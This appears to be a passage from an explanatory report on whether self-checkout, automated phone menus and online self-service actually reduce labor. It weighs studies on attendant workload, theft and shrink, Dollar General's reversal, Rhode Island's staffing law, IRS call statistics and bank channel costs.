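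SuperFood also limited the savings in other ways. According to one manager, the company wanted no more than 17 or 18 percent of its business to go through the machines, so that customers would still meet its staff. It kept one employee for every four machines, mainly to deter theft. Andrews cites a 2006 study by retail analysts in which customers needed help one time in three. The customer service manager thought about one machine broke down every day, and an outside company did the repairs, so its technicians' hours would not appear in the store's payroll.

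### What attendants do

ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (2022) gives the most detailed picture of the work left for staff. It surveyed 6,170 people who supervise self-checkout at nine large retailers in Europe, the United States and Australia. Of these, 59 percent usually worked alone, and 38 percent of those who did watched seven or more machines. A quarter of all the supervisors said they couldn't monitor all their machines, and another 38 percent could do so only when it was quiet. Among supervisors with up to four machines, 47 percent felt able to cope, compared with 26 percent of those with nine or more.

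Many of the supervisors' interruptions come from the design of the system. More than half said that each of these happened many times an hour: age checks, security tag removals, and alerts from the scales that check whether each bagged item was scanned. More than half also dealt at least hourly with barcodes that wouldn't scan, customers who couldn't find loose produce on the menu, and failed contactless payments.

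Supervisors also get less training. In a similar survey in 2011, two-thirds had received at least a day. By 2022, only 28 percent of those with any training had received that much, and 35 percent had received about an hour. About a third said that violence or verbal abuse happened at least weekly.

These figures need some caution. ECR Retail Loss is an industry group, and part of the money came from Everseen, which sells software for catching unscanned goods. The nine retailers volunteered, and one supplied half of the responses. Supervisors also have an incentive to say they need more colleagues, as 96 percent did. But an industry group has little to gain by reporting that retailers understaff self-checkout, which makes that finding easier to believe.

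Cashiers interviewed by Moradi and colleagues described work that is hard to measure in minutes. At a staffed lane they followed a routine and served one customer at a time, but at self-checkout they had to attend to several people at once, and almost every conversation began with a problem. A grocery cashier said that some thieves worked in pairs, with one setting off an alert to distract the attendant from the other. In quiet periods the job could be dull, and one attendant played games on his phone when the manager wasn't around. Some cashiers preferred this rhythm to scanning, while others would rather have stayed busy.

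Attendants tried to keep customers calm by blaming the machine for problems or by disguising their monitoring as extra help. This is also work, but it takes no separate time that a manager could record.

Self-checkout also changed the work in staffed lanes. Shoppers with a few items went to the machines, leaving cashiers with the full carts and, in some stores, no one to help with bagging. A cashier at a large general store said that managers timed transactions at the till while the next customer grew impatient. Comparing average staffed transaction times before and after the machines arrived would therefore make cashiers look slower because they were handling heavier baskets, and would leave out the extra lifting.

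Moradi and colleagues recruited their 22 participants through a workers' rights group, an online forum for retail workers and a Facebook advertisement. Only two had stopped working as cashiers, so the interviews include few people who left the job, whether or not the machines were the reason.

Understaffing also appears in a much larger sample. The Shift Project asked over 14,000 workers at 135 large American service companies how often there weren't enough people to get all the work done. In workplaces with self-checkout, 29 percent said "always" and 61 percent said "often" or "always", compared with 23 and 52 percent in workplaces without it. Workers with self-checkout were also 12 percent more likely to say that customers often or always bullied them.

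Workers beside self-checkout machines feel more shorthanded, perhaps because companies cut more paid hours than the machines saved. But the cause could run the other way, since a chain that can't fill its shifts has more reason to buy the machines, and several cashiers told Moradi and colleagues that their stores had been short of staff before self-checkout arrived. Understaffing also varies widely by company. At Trader Joe's, 3 percent of workers said their store was always understaffed, compared with 45 percent at Target and 47 percent at CVS. The Shift Project lists adjustments for the workers and the terms of their jobs, such as pay and union coverage, but not for the kind of store. Its sample also came from people who answered Facebook and Instagram advertisements.

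### Paid hours and total hours

Most of this evidence is consistent with a modest fall in paid hours at the checkout, mainly because stores chose not to fill vacancies. The evidence is too weak to show whether hours fell across whole stores, because some employees moved to other tasks and some of the new work went to repair companies.

A rough calculation of total work for the same two-minute basket assumes one attendant and six machines in constant use, which clear 98 baskets an hour. Counting the time the attendant spends watching as well as helping, each basket takes 37 seconds of paid labor, compared with 120 at a staffed lane. The shopper spends 220 seconds at the machine instead of 120 at the staffed lane. The total is 257 seconds per basket, compared with 240. The store pays for about 70 percent less labor per basket, but total work rises slightly unless shoppers also wait at least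 17 seconds less in the queue.

Small changes to these numbers reverse the answer. If shoppers now take only 60 seconds longer than a cashier, total work falls even with the same queue. If the machines are idle half the time, attendant time per basket doubles. The wide uncertainty about total work comes mostly from shoppers' time, because the only measurement of the gap between shoppers and cashiers is more than fifteen years old and there is no comparable measurement of the queue.

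The missing study would follow the same stores before and after they install or remove the machines, and time queues and checkouts for baskets of the same size. It would also record the paid hours of everyone involved, including attendants, security guards and repair technicians, and what cashiers did with any time they gained. To separate the effect of the machines from the effect of closing lanes, a chain could independently vary how many machines and cashier lanes it opens on randomly chosen days. None of this is especially difficult. Gong and Png persuaded a supermarket group to rotate its cashiers for 38 days, and Taylor and colleagues took their transaction times from the chain's existing records.

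## Why did some retailers remove self-checkout while most kept it?

Self-checkout lowers a store's wage bill but increases its stock losses, and whether a chain keeps the machines depends mostly on which effect is larger. Managers see the wage savings in the next payroll, but they see the losses only when staff count the stock, which many chains do once a year. The count shows how much is missing but not how it was lost. Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, interviewed retailers for ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018). One manager told him that the team running the stores could dismiss the cost of self-checkout because nobody had properly measured it.

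### How scanning by shoppers creates losses

Cashiers have practice scanning and usually gain nothing by leaving an item out, while self-checkout shoppers may have little practice and pay less if an item goes unrecorded. The most common result is a missed scan, where an item goes into the bag without registering. Shoppers may also pick the wrong product from the menu for loose produce, such as carrots instead of grapes. Some scan everything and then leave without paying, which retailers call a walkaway.

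In 2026 Matt Hopkins, also a criminologist at Leicester, published a much larger study for ECR Retail Loss, covering 39 retailers with combined sales of about €1 trillion a year. According to the University of Leicester, missed scans occur in 1 to 4.8 percent of self-checkout transactions and cost €2.50 each on average, which works out to between 2.5 and 12 cents per transaction. Wrong produce codes cost only about a third of a cent per transaction. Walkaways are much rarer than missed scans but cost €88 on average, so one walkaway per thousand transactions would add almost 9 cents to each transaction.

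Contactless payment makes it easier for customers to accidentally leave without paying, because a payment can fail without their noticing. ECR Retail Loss' *Tackling the Self-Checkout "Walkaway" Problem*, a 2025 survey of 18 retailers, describes customers who leave thinking they have paid. Almost all of the retailers thought the problem was getting worse, though several admitted they had no reliable data on it.

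Some scanning errors cost the store nothing at first. A shopper with six flavors of cat food may scan one tin six times, which charges the right price but leaves the stock records wrong. The store may then run out of the chicken flavor without reordering it and lose sales weeks later. Beck listed this among the costs of self-checkout but could not quantify it.

### Why mistakes and theft look alike

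A camera can show that a shopper bagged an item without scanning it, but not whether they did so on purpose. The retailers in Hopkins' study attributed between 6 and 80 percent of their losses from missed scans to theft. Deloitte, the consultancy, estimates that accidental mis-scanning causes about 23 percent of self-checkout losses, which would mean that theft causes most of the rest.

Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told The Grocer, a British trade magazine, that most of the loss comes from ordinary people making mistakes. He may be right, but a range of 6 to 80 percent is too wide to establish that. Hopkins also found that when a screen prompts shoppers to check or rescan an item, they correct the mistake more than 80 percent of the time. Honest shoppers would do that, but so would thieves who realized the machine had detected the problem.

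Items scanned twice are a better clue to how many missing items are honest mistakes, since nobody overcharges themselves on purpose. Beck had usable figures from three retailers that let shoppers scan items as they walk around the store and then check some of their baskets. Of the items with errors, 77 percent were missing from the bill and 23 percent were on it too many times. If honest mistakes were equally common in both directions, they would account for 23 of every 77 missing items, and theft could explain the other 54. But forgetting to scan an item is probably easier than scanning it twice, so the honest share is likely higher.

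Some of the missing items also suggest that shoppers were confused. At one British grocer, the product shoppers most often failed to scan was the reusable carrier bag, which many may have thought was free. The largest loss by value was a 20-pack of Budweiser, whose packaging carried more than one barcode. Anyone who scanned the wrong one might reasonably have believed the beer had registered.

The measured error rate also depends on how baskets are checked. In the usual spot check, an employee looks at a few items in the basket, and these checks found an error 2.88 percent of the time. One retailer instead rescanned everything in nearly 20,000 randomly chosen baskets and found an error in 43.4 percent. Beck calculated that a shopper with 20 items has a 30 percent chance of making at least one error, and a shopper with 100 items almost 90 percent. Both figures are roughly what you would expect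 if shoppers got one item in fifty wrong.

### What the 2026 study measured

Hopkins found that 54 percent of transactions in stores with self-checkout now go through the machines. The university's announcement attributes this to customer preference, but the figure also reflects how many staffed lanes the stores leave open. Shrink rose by an average of 22 percent in the first year after installation, and The Grocer adds that it was 33 percent higher in stores with machines than in stores without them. The effect varied widely by retailer, store type and customers, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026). Chains may also have put machines in busier, larger stores that would have lost more anyway.

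Two British trade magazines reported different measures of loss. According to The Grocer, self-checkout losses have grown since 2018 as a share of total store sales. Convenience Store reported that total losses are no higher than in 2018 and took this as a sign that retailers are managing the machines better. Both can be true if shoppers are using self-checkout more. If they still fail to pay for the same fraction of the goods they take through it but now take twice as many, self-checkout losses double as a share of store sales. Total losses can stay level if other losses fall, for example because fewer goods pass through staffed lanes. Use did grow, and Fortune (2023) cited an industry survey in which self-checkout handled 30 percent of American grocery transactions in 2021, almost double its share in 2018.

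Several countermeasures seem to work. Monitors that show shoppers video of themselves cut losses by 12 percent, and software that detects missed scans cut them by 9 percent. One retailer that installed exit gates reported 28 percent fewer walkaways, and its store losses fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percent of sales over 12 months. That would save $30,000 to $40,000 a year at a store selling $10 million. Some of the drop may be unrelated to self-checkout, since gates also hinder people who walk out with goods they never took to a checkout. *Retail Shrink Statistics*, from the software firm Everseen, draws partly on the same research and adds that better training for supervisors cut losses by 0.23 percent of sales.

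The on-screen prompt also has customers check the scanning, which a cashier does at a staffed lane. Gates and extra supervisors reduce the savings that led the store to buy the machines. Two large retailers in Beck's study had switched off the scales that check each bagged item, mainly to reduce alerts, giving up some protection against theft.

### The break-even sum

Beck concluded from his evidence that for every 1 percent of a store's sales that goes through self-checkout, shrink rises by about 1 basis point of total sales. *New Report Reveals the Extent of Losses from Self-Checkout*, published by NCR Voyix, which sells the machines, gives the example of a store with 25 percent of its sales at self-checkout, which could lose an additional 0.25 percent of total sales. That additional loss equals 1 percent of the store's self-checkout sales.

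A store that sells $10 million a year and takes half of it at self-checkout would lose

50 × 0.01% × $10,000,000 = $50,000 a year

At $20 an hour, $50,000 would pay for 2,500 hours of staff time, or about 48 hours a week for a year. The machines have to save more paid labor than this before they begin to cover their own cost.

The same arithmetic applies to a single basket. A minute of staff time costs 33 cents, which equals the expected 1 percent loss on $33 of goods, so the store needs to save at least a minute of paid time for every $33 of goods that shoppers scan. In the previous section's rough calculation, self-checkout saved 83 seconds of paid time on a two-minute basket, worth 46 cents. The expected loss on a $50 basket is 50 cents, so the store is worse off even if the machine is free. On a $25 basket, the loss is only 25 cents and the store comes out ahead.

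Moving small baskets to self-checkout usually saves a store more cashier time per dollar of sales, because payment takes about as long for three items as for thirty. Stores seem to get mostly small baskets at the machines. Neerman (2026), in *Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage*, reports that self-checkout handled 54 percent of transactions in Hopkins' study but 41 percent of sales. The average self-checkout basket was therefore worth about 60 percent as much as the average basket at a staffed lane.

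Beck's rule depends partly on judgment. His most direct evidence was video of €72 billion of sales at two companies, where missed scans were 0.44 percent of self-checkout sales. He raised this to 1 percent to allow for wrong codes, walkaways and what he had learned in interviews. His other data fit the higher figure fairly well. Stores with 55 to 60 percent of transactions at self-checkout had shrink about 21 basis points higher than stores with a share in the low thirties, or a little under 1 basis point for each extra percentage point. But Beck couldn't check whether the stores were otherwise alike. He also had no data on losses that self-checkout might prevent, such as cashiers letting friends' shopping through unscanned.

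Hopkins' results suggest a lower cost. Beck used an average shrink of 0.67 percent of sales for grocery stores, and 33 percent of that is about 0.22 percent of sales, or $22,000 a year for the $10 million store. But the retailers who measured walkaways in the 2025 survey typically put them at 0.3 to 0.7 percent of self-checkout sales, and adding missed scans could bring the total to 1 percent or more.

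A much higher estimate comes from Grabango, a company that sold technology to replace checkouts altogether. According to Kiosk Marketplace, Grabango used cameras to analyze nearly 5,000 transactions and put shrink at 3.5 percent of sales at self-checkout, compared with 0.21 percent at staffed lanes. The grocery workers' union, UFCW, uses a similar figure in its campaign, saying self-checkout causes 16 times as many lost sales as cashiers. Grabango stood to benefit from a high estimate, and its sample was small. It found errors in 0.32 percent of cashier transactions, which would be only 16 transactions even if all 5,000 had been at staffed lanes.

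| Estimate of the extra loss | Yearly cost to a $10 million store with half its sales at self-checkout | Staff hours at $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed scans on video, 0.44% of self-checkout sales | $22,000 | 1,100 |
| Hopkins' 33% gap, applied to shrink of 0.67% | $22,000 | 1,100 |
| Beck's rule, 1% of self-checkout sales | $50,000 | 2,500 |
| Grabango, about 3.3% above staffed lanes | $165,000 | 8,250 |

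If the store sells $50 baskets and saves 83 seconds of paid time on each, it saves about 2,300 hours a year. This is enough under the two lowest estimates but not under the others, so sensible managers could disagree about whether to keep the same machines. The figures may also overstate the cost of shrink because they value it at shelf prices, which include the store's markup.

### Dollar General

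The largest reversal was at Dollar General, which runs about 20,000 small American stores and had put self-checkout in more than 11,000 of them by the end of 2022. In December 2023 its chief executive, Todd Vasos, told investors that the company had come to rely on the machines too much. The following March it announced that it would remove self-checkout from the 300 stores with the worst shrink, turn some or all of the machines in about 9,000 others into staffed checkouts, and limit self-checkout to five items in most of the remaining stores. By the end of May it had converted 12,000 stores. TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026) counts this as removing self-checkout, though in many stores an employee began operating the checkout that customers had been using.

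Dollar General later reported that shrink had fallen by 68 basis points from a year earlier and, in a subsequent report, by about 80. On annual sales of roughly $40 billion, 80 basis points is about $320 million.

The conversions probably don't account for all of the improvement. In 2023, before they began, the company committed about $150 million to extra hours for store staff, who can deter theft and keep better track of stock. It was also cutting the number of products it sold and the amount of stock in each store, which left less to steal, damage or miscount. Because it converted the stores with the worst shrink first, some of those would likely have improved anyway.

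Everseen reports that Kroger, Target and the clothing discounter TJX, like Dollar General, told investors in early 2026 that their shrink had fallen. Kroger had kept its self-checkout machines, and Target had only limited their use. SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study* reports that American retailers saw less shoplifting in 2025, so part of Dollar General's drop in shrink may reflect a nationwide decline in theft.

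By a rough estimate from Beck's rule, shrink at the 12,000 stores would have fallen by about 50 basis points if self-checkout had gone from half of their sales to none. Spread over the whole chain, that would be about 30 basis points, less than half of the improvement the company reported. The true effect may be larger, because the rule comes from bigger stores where somebody usually watched the machines.

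Dollar General's stores sell about $2 million a year each, so an improvement of 80 basis points of sales is worth $16,000 per store. At $20 an hour, this pays for 800 hours of work, or a little over two hours a day, which is far too little for a separate cashier all day. Removing self-checkout makes sense mainly because an employee was already in the store stocking shelves and could walk to the till when a customer was ready.

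Store size matters for the same reason. If 15 customers an hour each need two minutes of a cashier's time, one employee can serve them all and have half the hour left for other work. Self-checkout with a full-time attendant would save no labor. It saves labor only if nobody watches the machines, and then losses rise. A large supermarket serving 100 customers an hour can share one attendant among six machines, so it can save wages and still have someone watching for theft.

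### Booths, Target and Amazon

Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, announced in November 2023 that it would remove self-checkout from 26 of its 28 stores. It cited customers who found the machines slow, unreliable and impersonal. It also sells a lot of loose fruit, vegetables and bakery goods, which shoppers have to find on a menu. Booths kept the machines in two Lake District stores that get very busy with tourists, where self-checkout was most likely to shorten queues.

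Target kept its machines but in March 2024 limited them to purchases of 10 items or fewer in most of its nearly 2,000 American stores, and it promised to open more staffed lanes. Target said that self-checkout had been twice as fast in the stores where it tried this. Much of that improvement would come from keeping shoppers with full carts off the machines, and the figure doesn't show whether those shoppers waited longer for a cashier. The break-even calculation suggests that the limit could also reduce losses while keeping most of the wage saving.

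With its Just Walk Out camera system, Amazon tried to eliminate scanning by both cashiers and shoppers. In April 2024 it said it would replace the system in its larger Amazon Fresh grocery stores in the United States with Dash Carts, which register goods as shoppers put them in. Amazon said it made the change because customers wanted to see their spending and savings as they shopped. It continued to offer Just Walk Out for smaller shops, including those run by other businesses.

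TechSpot reported that Amazon abandoned the idea after "admitting" that it had passed the work to remote cashiers in India, which goes further than Amazon's own account. Dilip Kumar, the Amazon Web Services vice president responsible for the technology, denied that month that staff watched shoppers remotely, but said that the workers who labeled data might also check a small minority of visits when the system couldn't reliably identify what someone had bought. The Information had reported 70 percent, and Amazon has not published a figure that would settle the difference.

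Even if Kumar is right, eliminating the scanning required cameras throughout the store and people to train and correct the software. Amazon has since announced that it would close its 19 Fresh stores in Britain, according to Which?'s *How AI and tech are changing in-store supermarket shopping*. The article also describes Waitrose trying carts that recognize products and Morrisons planning to. These carts eliminate most of the scanning by having the shopper do a little work at the cart.

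### The chains that kept the machines

Headlines about a retreat from self-checkout usually group together different decisions. TechSpot names Walmart, Costco and Kroger as chains that have put more staff at their machines, which suggests they expect to keep them. The UFCW lists Walmart among companies that have begun pulling back. Walmart replaced self-checkout with staffed lanes at a few stores, including one in Shrewsbury, Missouri, in 2024, but it described these as local decisions that reflected customer and staff feedback and how people shopped there. It has not announced a chain-wide withdrawal like Dollar General's.

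Retailers' spending plans are less clear. The 2026 survey behind TechSpot's headline asked 340 retailers where they intended to invest, and 36 percent named self-checkout, down seven percentage points from the year before. It was the least popular technology on the list and the only one whose share fell. Toast, which ran the survey, sells checkout systems and software. Because the question was about new investment, a supermarket that bought enough machines in 2021 could leave self-checkout out of its answer and still use all of them. The fall suggests that growth may be slowing, as one would expect when most large grocers already have the machines.

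Santiago Gallino, a professor at the Wharton business school, expects self-checkout to stay but thinks some retailers will choose more carefully when and how to use it. He told Knowledge at Wharton that stores without cashiers also lose information, such as customers' answers when asked whether they found everything. This loss would be hard to include in the break-even calculation, but it may matter more to a small chain that sells on service than to a discounter.

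Keeping the machines also doesn't prove that they save money. A chain can't recover the purchase price, so it only has to consider whether the wages it saves from now on exceed the losses and running costs. Removing the machines means hiring cashiers and rebuilding the front of the store, and competitors may have shorter queues in the meantime. So a machine that would be a poor purchase today can still be worth keeping, at least until it wears out.

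### Laws that require staff

Some lawmakers want to limit stores' use of self-checkout. An early example is a Long Beach, California, ordinance that took effect in September 2025. It requires grocery stores and large pharmacies to have an employee for every three self-checkout machines in use and at least one open staffed lane, and it limits shoppers to 15 items at the machines. Some supermarkets responded by closing their machines, which sends customers back to staffed lanes but doesn't by itself create jobs. No published study seems to have measured how paid hours, queues or theft changed.

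Costa Mesa, another southern California city, has adopted rules. In June 2026 the Rhode Island General Assembly passed the first statewide law, the *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026). From January 1, 2027, grocery stores there must run at least one staffed lane for every three self-checkout machines in operation. Employees monitoring the machines can't do other work at the same time. The ratio does not apply before 8 a.m., after 8 p.m. or during severe weather and other emergencies. According to PYMNTS's *Self-Checkout Rules Could Reshape Store Tech Spending* (2026), lawmakers in seven other states, including California, Massachusetts and Ohio, have considered their own rules.

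Supporters of limits on self-checkout say the machines harm both customers and workers. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026), Senate President Valarie Lawson described shoppers, especially older ones, waiting for an overworked employee to fix a problem. Representative Megan Cotter argued that stores use the machines to cut jobs and hours, which pushes some cashiers into part-time work and onto public assistance. Limits would also guarantee a cashier for shoppers who want one, at least during the day.

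Retailers argued that the state was interfering in ordinary business decisions. The Rhode Island Retail Federation warned of longer lines and higher labor costs, and said stores needed flexibility when short of staff. The federation's letter opposed a stricter draft, which would have capped each store at eight machines and required a staffed lane for every two machines in use. O'Leary, an executive at the supermarket chains Shaw's and Star Market, also objected, linking new technology in grocery stores with a growing workforce. In Food Trade News' *Rhode Island and Costa Mesa Rules* (2026), opponents add that stores need to adjust staffing as the number of customers changes through the day.

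Either side could be right about the queues, depending on how stores comply. At the speeds assumed earlier, a store with six machines, one attendant and one cashier who takes two minutes per basket would serve about 128 customers an hour. It could meet the new ratio by adding a second cashier, which would raise this to about 158, or by shutting three machines and keeping the same staff, which would lower it to 79. Adding a cashier would shorten the line at busy times, while shutting machines would save the store money but make customers wait longer.

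The penalties may not be enough to change this. A first violation brings only a warning. After that, the daily fine is four hours' pay for the store's best-paid hourly clerk, up to $500. An extra cashier from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. costs twelve hours' pay, so a store considering only the daily fine could save money by ignoring the law. The threat is stronger if a store still doesn't comply 30 days after receiving notice, because the violation then also falls under the state's deceptive trade practices law.

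An earlier Rhode Island bill, proposed in 2023, would have required stores to pay customers for the work by giving 10 percent off to anyone who scanned ten or more items at self-checkout, according to Coupons in the News (2023). A lobbyist for the Greater Providence Chamber of Commerce said it would lead to long lines and higher prices. On a $50 basket, the discount would have been $5, more than ten times the 46 cents in wages the store saves in the example above. Stores would almost certainly have stopped accepting large baskets at self-checkout or removed the machines. Even the 5 percent that a Virginia shopper told Fortune she deserved would cost the store $2.50 on the same basket.

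## Do automated phone lines and online self-service cut the work of customer service?

Unlike self-checkout shoppers, who almost always go home with their groceries, people who call a bank or an insurer may hang up with the problem unsolved, then call again, write a letter or give up on a refund. A fair count of the work has to include these failed attempts, but companies mostly record the contacts they receive, not the problems behind them.

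### How a phone menu handles a call

A phone menu, also called interactive voice response (IVR), is an automated system that answers calls with a recorded list of options. The caller presses a key or says what they want, and each choice leads to another list, a recorded message or a task that the software can do, such as reading out a balance once the caller has keyed in an account number. Twilio, which sells phone software, also lists making payments, scheduling appointments and canceling subscriptions in *IVR analytics*. If the caller needs something else, the software puts them in a queue for an employee, ideally one who deals with that kind of problem.

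Automated phone lines eliminate some of the work, because no employee has to look up an account balance and read it out. The rest moves to the caller, who works out which menu option fits the problem and keys in details that an employee would otherwise have typed.

Many callers try to avoid automated phone menus. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* describes people who press zero repeatedly or say "agent" without listening to the options. McKinsey also says that many phone menus fail at their main purpose, cutting call-center costs, and that one large American mobile operator scrapped its menu because it frustrated customers so much. McKinsey sells advice to companies with this problem, so it has some incentive to describe the problem as common.

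### Containment and resolution

Companies often judge a phone menu by its *containment*, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human, whether or not the problem was solved. CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* explains that this was a reasonable measure for early phone menus, which companies installed to keep simple calls away from staff. *Resolution* is the share of contacts in which the customer's problem was solved, so a caller who gives up and hangs up counts toward containment but not resolution.

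Suppose 100 people call a company, and its staff solve every problem that reaches them. The company then makes the option to speak to a person harder to find.

| | Original menu | Staff harder to reach | Staff harder to reach, and 20 people call back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Solved in the menu | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hung up unsolved | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Reached staff | 60 | 40 | 60 |
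| Containment | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Resolution | 90% | 70% | 75% |

In the last column, containment is ten points higher than with the original menu, although staff took as many calls and solved the same problems. All the new menu did was add 20 wasted calls. If those 20 people had gone to a branch or sent an email instead, containment would have stayed at 60 percent, and the work would have appeared in another department's figures.

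Containment can also make a good menu look bad, because it falls when the software quickly passes a fraud victim to an employee. NICE CXone's *Containment Insights* describes software that lists the 500 most common paths callers took through the menu before leaving it early, which can help a company investigate why they left. But a path ending in a hang-up doesn't show whether the caller had already heard the answer.

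### What the US tax agency counts

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, receives about 100 million calls a year and publishes enough figures to show how much depends on the measure. In the 2024 filing season it achieved a "level of service" of 87.6 percent on its main lines, according to Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Improving IRS Telephone Service* (2024), a report by an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers. Its staff answered only 32.1 percent of calls. The measure is roughly

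level of service = calls answered ÷ (calls answered + calls lost in the queue)

The formula leaves out callers who hang up in the menu because they never joined the queue. The two percentages also seem to cover different lines, which would explain part of the gap. TIGTA's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025), an audit by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, reports a level of service of 63 percent across all staffed lines. That is still about twice the share of calls that staff answered.

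In fiscal 2024, IRS staff answered 31 percent of calls to the agency and automation answered 18 percent, leaving about half unanswered. Nobody knows how many of the automated answers gave callers what they needed. In 2018 the Taxpayer Advocate Service pointed out that callers had no way to say whether a recorded message had answered their question, and that people sent to the wrong automated service had to start over.

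The IRS got better at answering the phone mostly by hiring, adding about 5,000 telephone staff in fiscal 2023. Based on the percentages, calls answered by staff rose from about 23 million in fiscal 2022 to 31 million in fiscal 2024, while calls answered by automation fell from about 29 million to 18 million. Total calls also fell, from 173 million to 99 million. Pandemic delays had given people more reasons to call in fiscal 2022, and some of that year's calls were probably repeat attempts by people who couldn't get through.

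Waiting times have a similar problem. The IRS reported an average wait of three minutes in the 2024 filing season, but TIGTA found that this covered only the main lines and that waits on the others averaged 17 to 19 minutes. The IRS also counts the wait after a transfer separately, so a caller who waits four minutes, then six more after a transfer, is recorded as having two waits averaging five minutes. Employees transferred about a third of calls unresolved at least once in fiscal 2024. Staff answered more than 30 million calls that year, so each extra minute of average waiting added at least 500,000 hours to callers' total waiting time.

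The inspector general recommended publishing figures for all lines throughout the year. The IRS refused, partly because it thought publishing more waiting times would confuse the public. It is developing a measure similar to *first-contact resolution*, the share of calls in which an employee solves the problem without a transfer or a callback. This would be a large improvement, although it would still leave out people who gave up before anyone answered.

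### When a website leads to more calls

Companies have a strong reason to move customers from the phone to a website. *An Information Stock Model of Customer Behavior in Multichannel Customer Support Services* (Jerath, Kumar and Netessine, 2015) cites an industry estimate that a company spends $0.24 on a website contact and $5.50 on a phone call. Companies save this money only if website visits replace calls.

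Kumar and Telang (2012), in *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, studied the call center of a large US health insurer. They compared changes in phone calls among customers who used the insurer's website with changes among those who didn't. Overall, using the website raised calls by 14 percent. Calls fell by 29 percent for information that was clear and easy to find, but rose substantially for ambiguous information. The website showed people many details of their claims and coverage that they might otherwise never have seen. Someone who reads that a claim is "under review", for example, may call to ask whether they owe money.

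Simply comparing website users with other customers would have made the website appear to increase calls even more. At the insurer that Jerath and his coauthors studied, the 35 percent of customers who had registered for the website made 64 percent of the phone calls, partly because people who use their insurance heavily are more likely to register. Measuring changes in customers' calls avoids most of this problem, and Kumar and Telang report several checks for it. It is harder to rule out that some people began using the website because of a new illness, which would have made them call more anyway.

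Registered customers in the study by Jerath and colleagues made an average of 1.74 calls and 3.13 website visits a year. At the industry's prices, the insurer would save about $16 a year per customer if each visit replaced a call, but would spend about $2 a year more per customer if using the website raised calls by 14 percent.

### What a phone call is worth

Jerath and colleagues also followed 2,462 registered customers for 30 months to estimate how well phone calls and website visits each met their need for information. In their model, this need grows when a customer files a claim and shrinks when the customer calls or visits the website. They estimated the size of each effect from how often customers made contact afterwards. One phone call reduced the need as much as 2.2 website visits did.

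For the insurer, the website still delivers more than ten times as much information per dollar as calls do. If a call takes ten minutes, including the menu and the wait, the website saves the customer time only when each visit takes less than about four and a half minutes. The study had no data on how long either took. It also used customers' later behavior to infer what they had learned, so a customer who gave up on the website and never called would look like one who had found the answer.

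One large group of customers tended to avoid the website, and a smaller group strongly preferred it. The choice also depended on the type of question. Customers went online for routine requests such as a new ID card or a password change, which cluster around the yearly contract renewal, and called after medical treatment.

### Online banking and the cost of serving a customer

Online banking seems more likely to save work, since most of what customers do there is simple. In *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels*, Campbell and Frei (2009) studied a US bank with more than 3,000 branches. They took about 40,000 customers who signed up for online banking in 2006 and used it, and matched each one with a customer who had signed up but never used it. Each pair had similar accounts, balances and previous use of the bank. They give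 costs relative to the cost of a branch transaction because the bank kept its actual costs confidential.

| Channel | Cost of one transaction | Transactions a month before | Change | Monthly cost before | Monthly cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 1.00 | 1.75 | +9% | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| Call center | 0.94 | 0.31 | +4% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Cash machine | 0.31 | 3.41 | −10% | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Automated phone line | 0.18 | 2.90 | −59% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
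| Online | 0.09 | 0 | 10 new | 0 | 0.90 |
| Total | | 8.37 | | 3.62 | 4.27 |

Among the more active half of online users, online banking mostly replaced other automated services. These customers called the automated line much less often and used cash machines a little less, but they visited the branch and called the staffed center slightly more. The estimated cost of serving them rose by 18 percent. The study's main estimate is that their total transactions rose by 28 percent compared with the matched customers, although their simple average more than doubled, from 8.4 a month to 17.5.

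The cost increase is less certain than the rise in branch visits, because nearly all of it comes from pricing each online transaction at 0.09. That price is an average that includes equipment the bank had already bought. In the two years before the study, the bank's online transactions grew by 150 percent and its online costs by 50 percent, which suggests that an extra transaction cost about a third of the average. At that price, ten online transactions would add 0.30 instead of 0.90, and the total would barely change. However, the savings at cash machines and on the automated phone line would shrink for the same reason, because the bank still has to run the machines. At either price, the branches and the call center, which employ most of the staff, had no less work to do.

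Monthly profit per customer fell by about 6 percent relative to the matched customers. The fall doesn't reflect the cost of the extra transactions, because the bank assigned the same costs to everyone with the same accounts when it calculated profit. Campbell and Frei suggest that online customers managed their money better, for example by avoiding fees. If so, the lost profit largely went to the customers.

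The bank also benefited by keeping more customers. Customers who made ten online transactions a month were about two percentage points more likely to stay for three years than those who made none. Since 29 percent of customers without online banking left over that period, that is about 7 percent fewer departures.

### Easier contact brings more of it

In about 90 percent of the bank's online transactions, customers were looking at their balance or recent history. Becker's idea of a full price, which includes time as well as money, explains why there were so many. Checking a balance used to take a trip or a phone call, but online it takes almost no time, so people do it more often. Some then notice something they want to discuss with a person.

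In a similar case from medicine, patients use *e-visits* to consult a doctor through online messages. *The Impact of E-Visits on Visit Frequencies and Patient Health*, a study of nearly 100,000 patients at a US health system between 2008 and 2013, found that e-visits led to about 6 percent more office visits, even though they could replace appointments. Doctors who adopted them accepted 15 percent fewer new patients each month, so easier access for existing patients left less room for new ones.

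Other evidence from medicine points the opposite way. Kim, Kagel and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Doctor-Patient Portal Use on Health Care Utilization Rates*, found that patients' use of an online portal cut office visits by 14 percent a year and phone calls by 19 percent over three years. Patients tended to become active on the portal after a burst of visits and calls, so some of the later fall may reflect recovery, though the portal may well have helped too.

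More contact isn't necessarily waste, because a customer who checks a balance ten times a month gets more from the service than one who checks it twice. But companies usually forecast savings by assuming that the number of requests will stay the same and each will cost less to handle. If customers make more requests, the company saves less than it forecast, even when each request does cost less.

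### The harder calls stay

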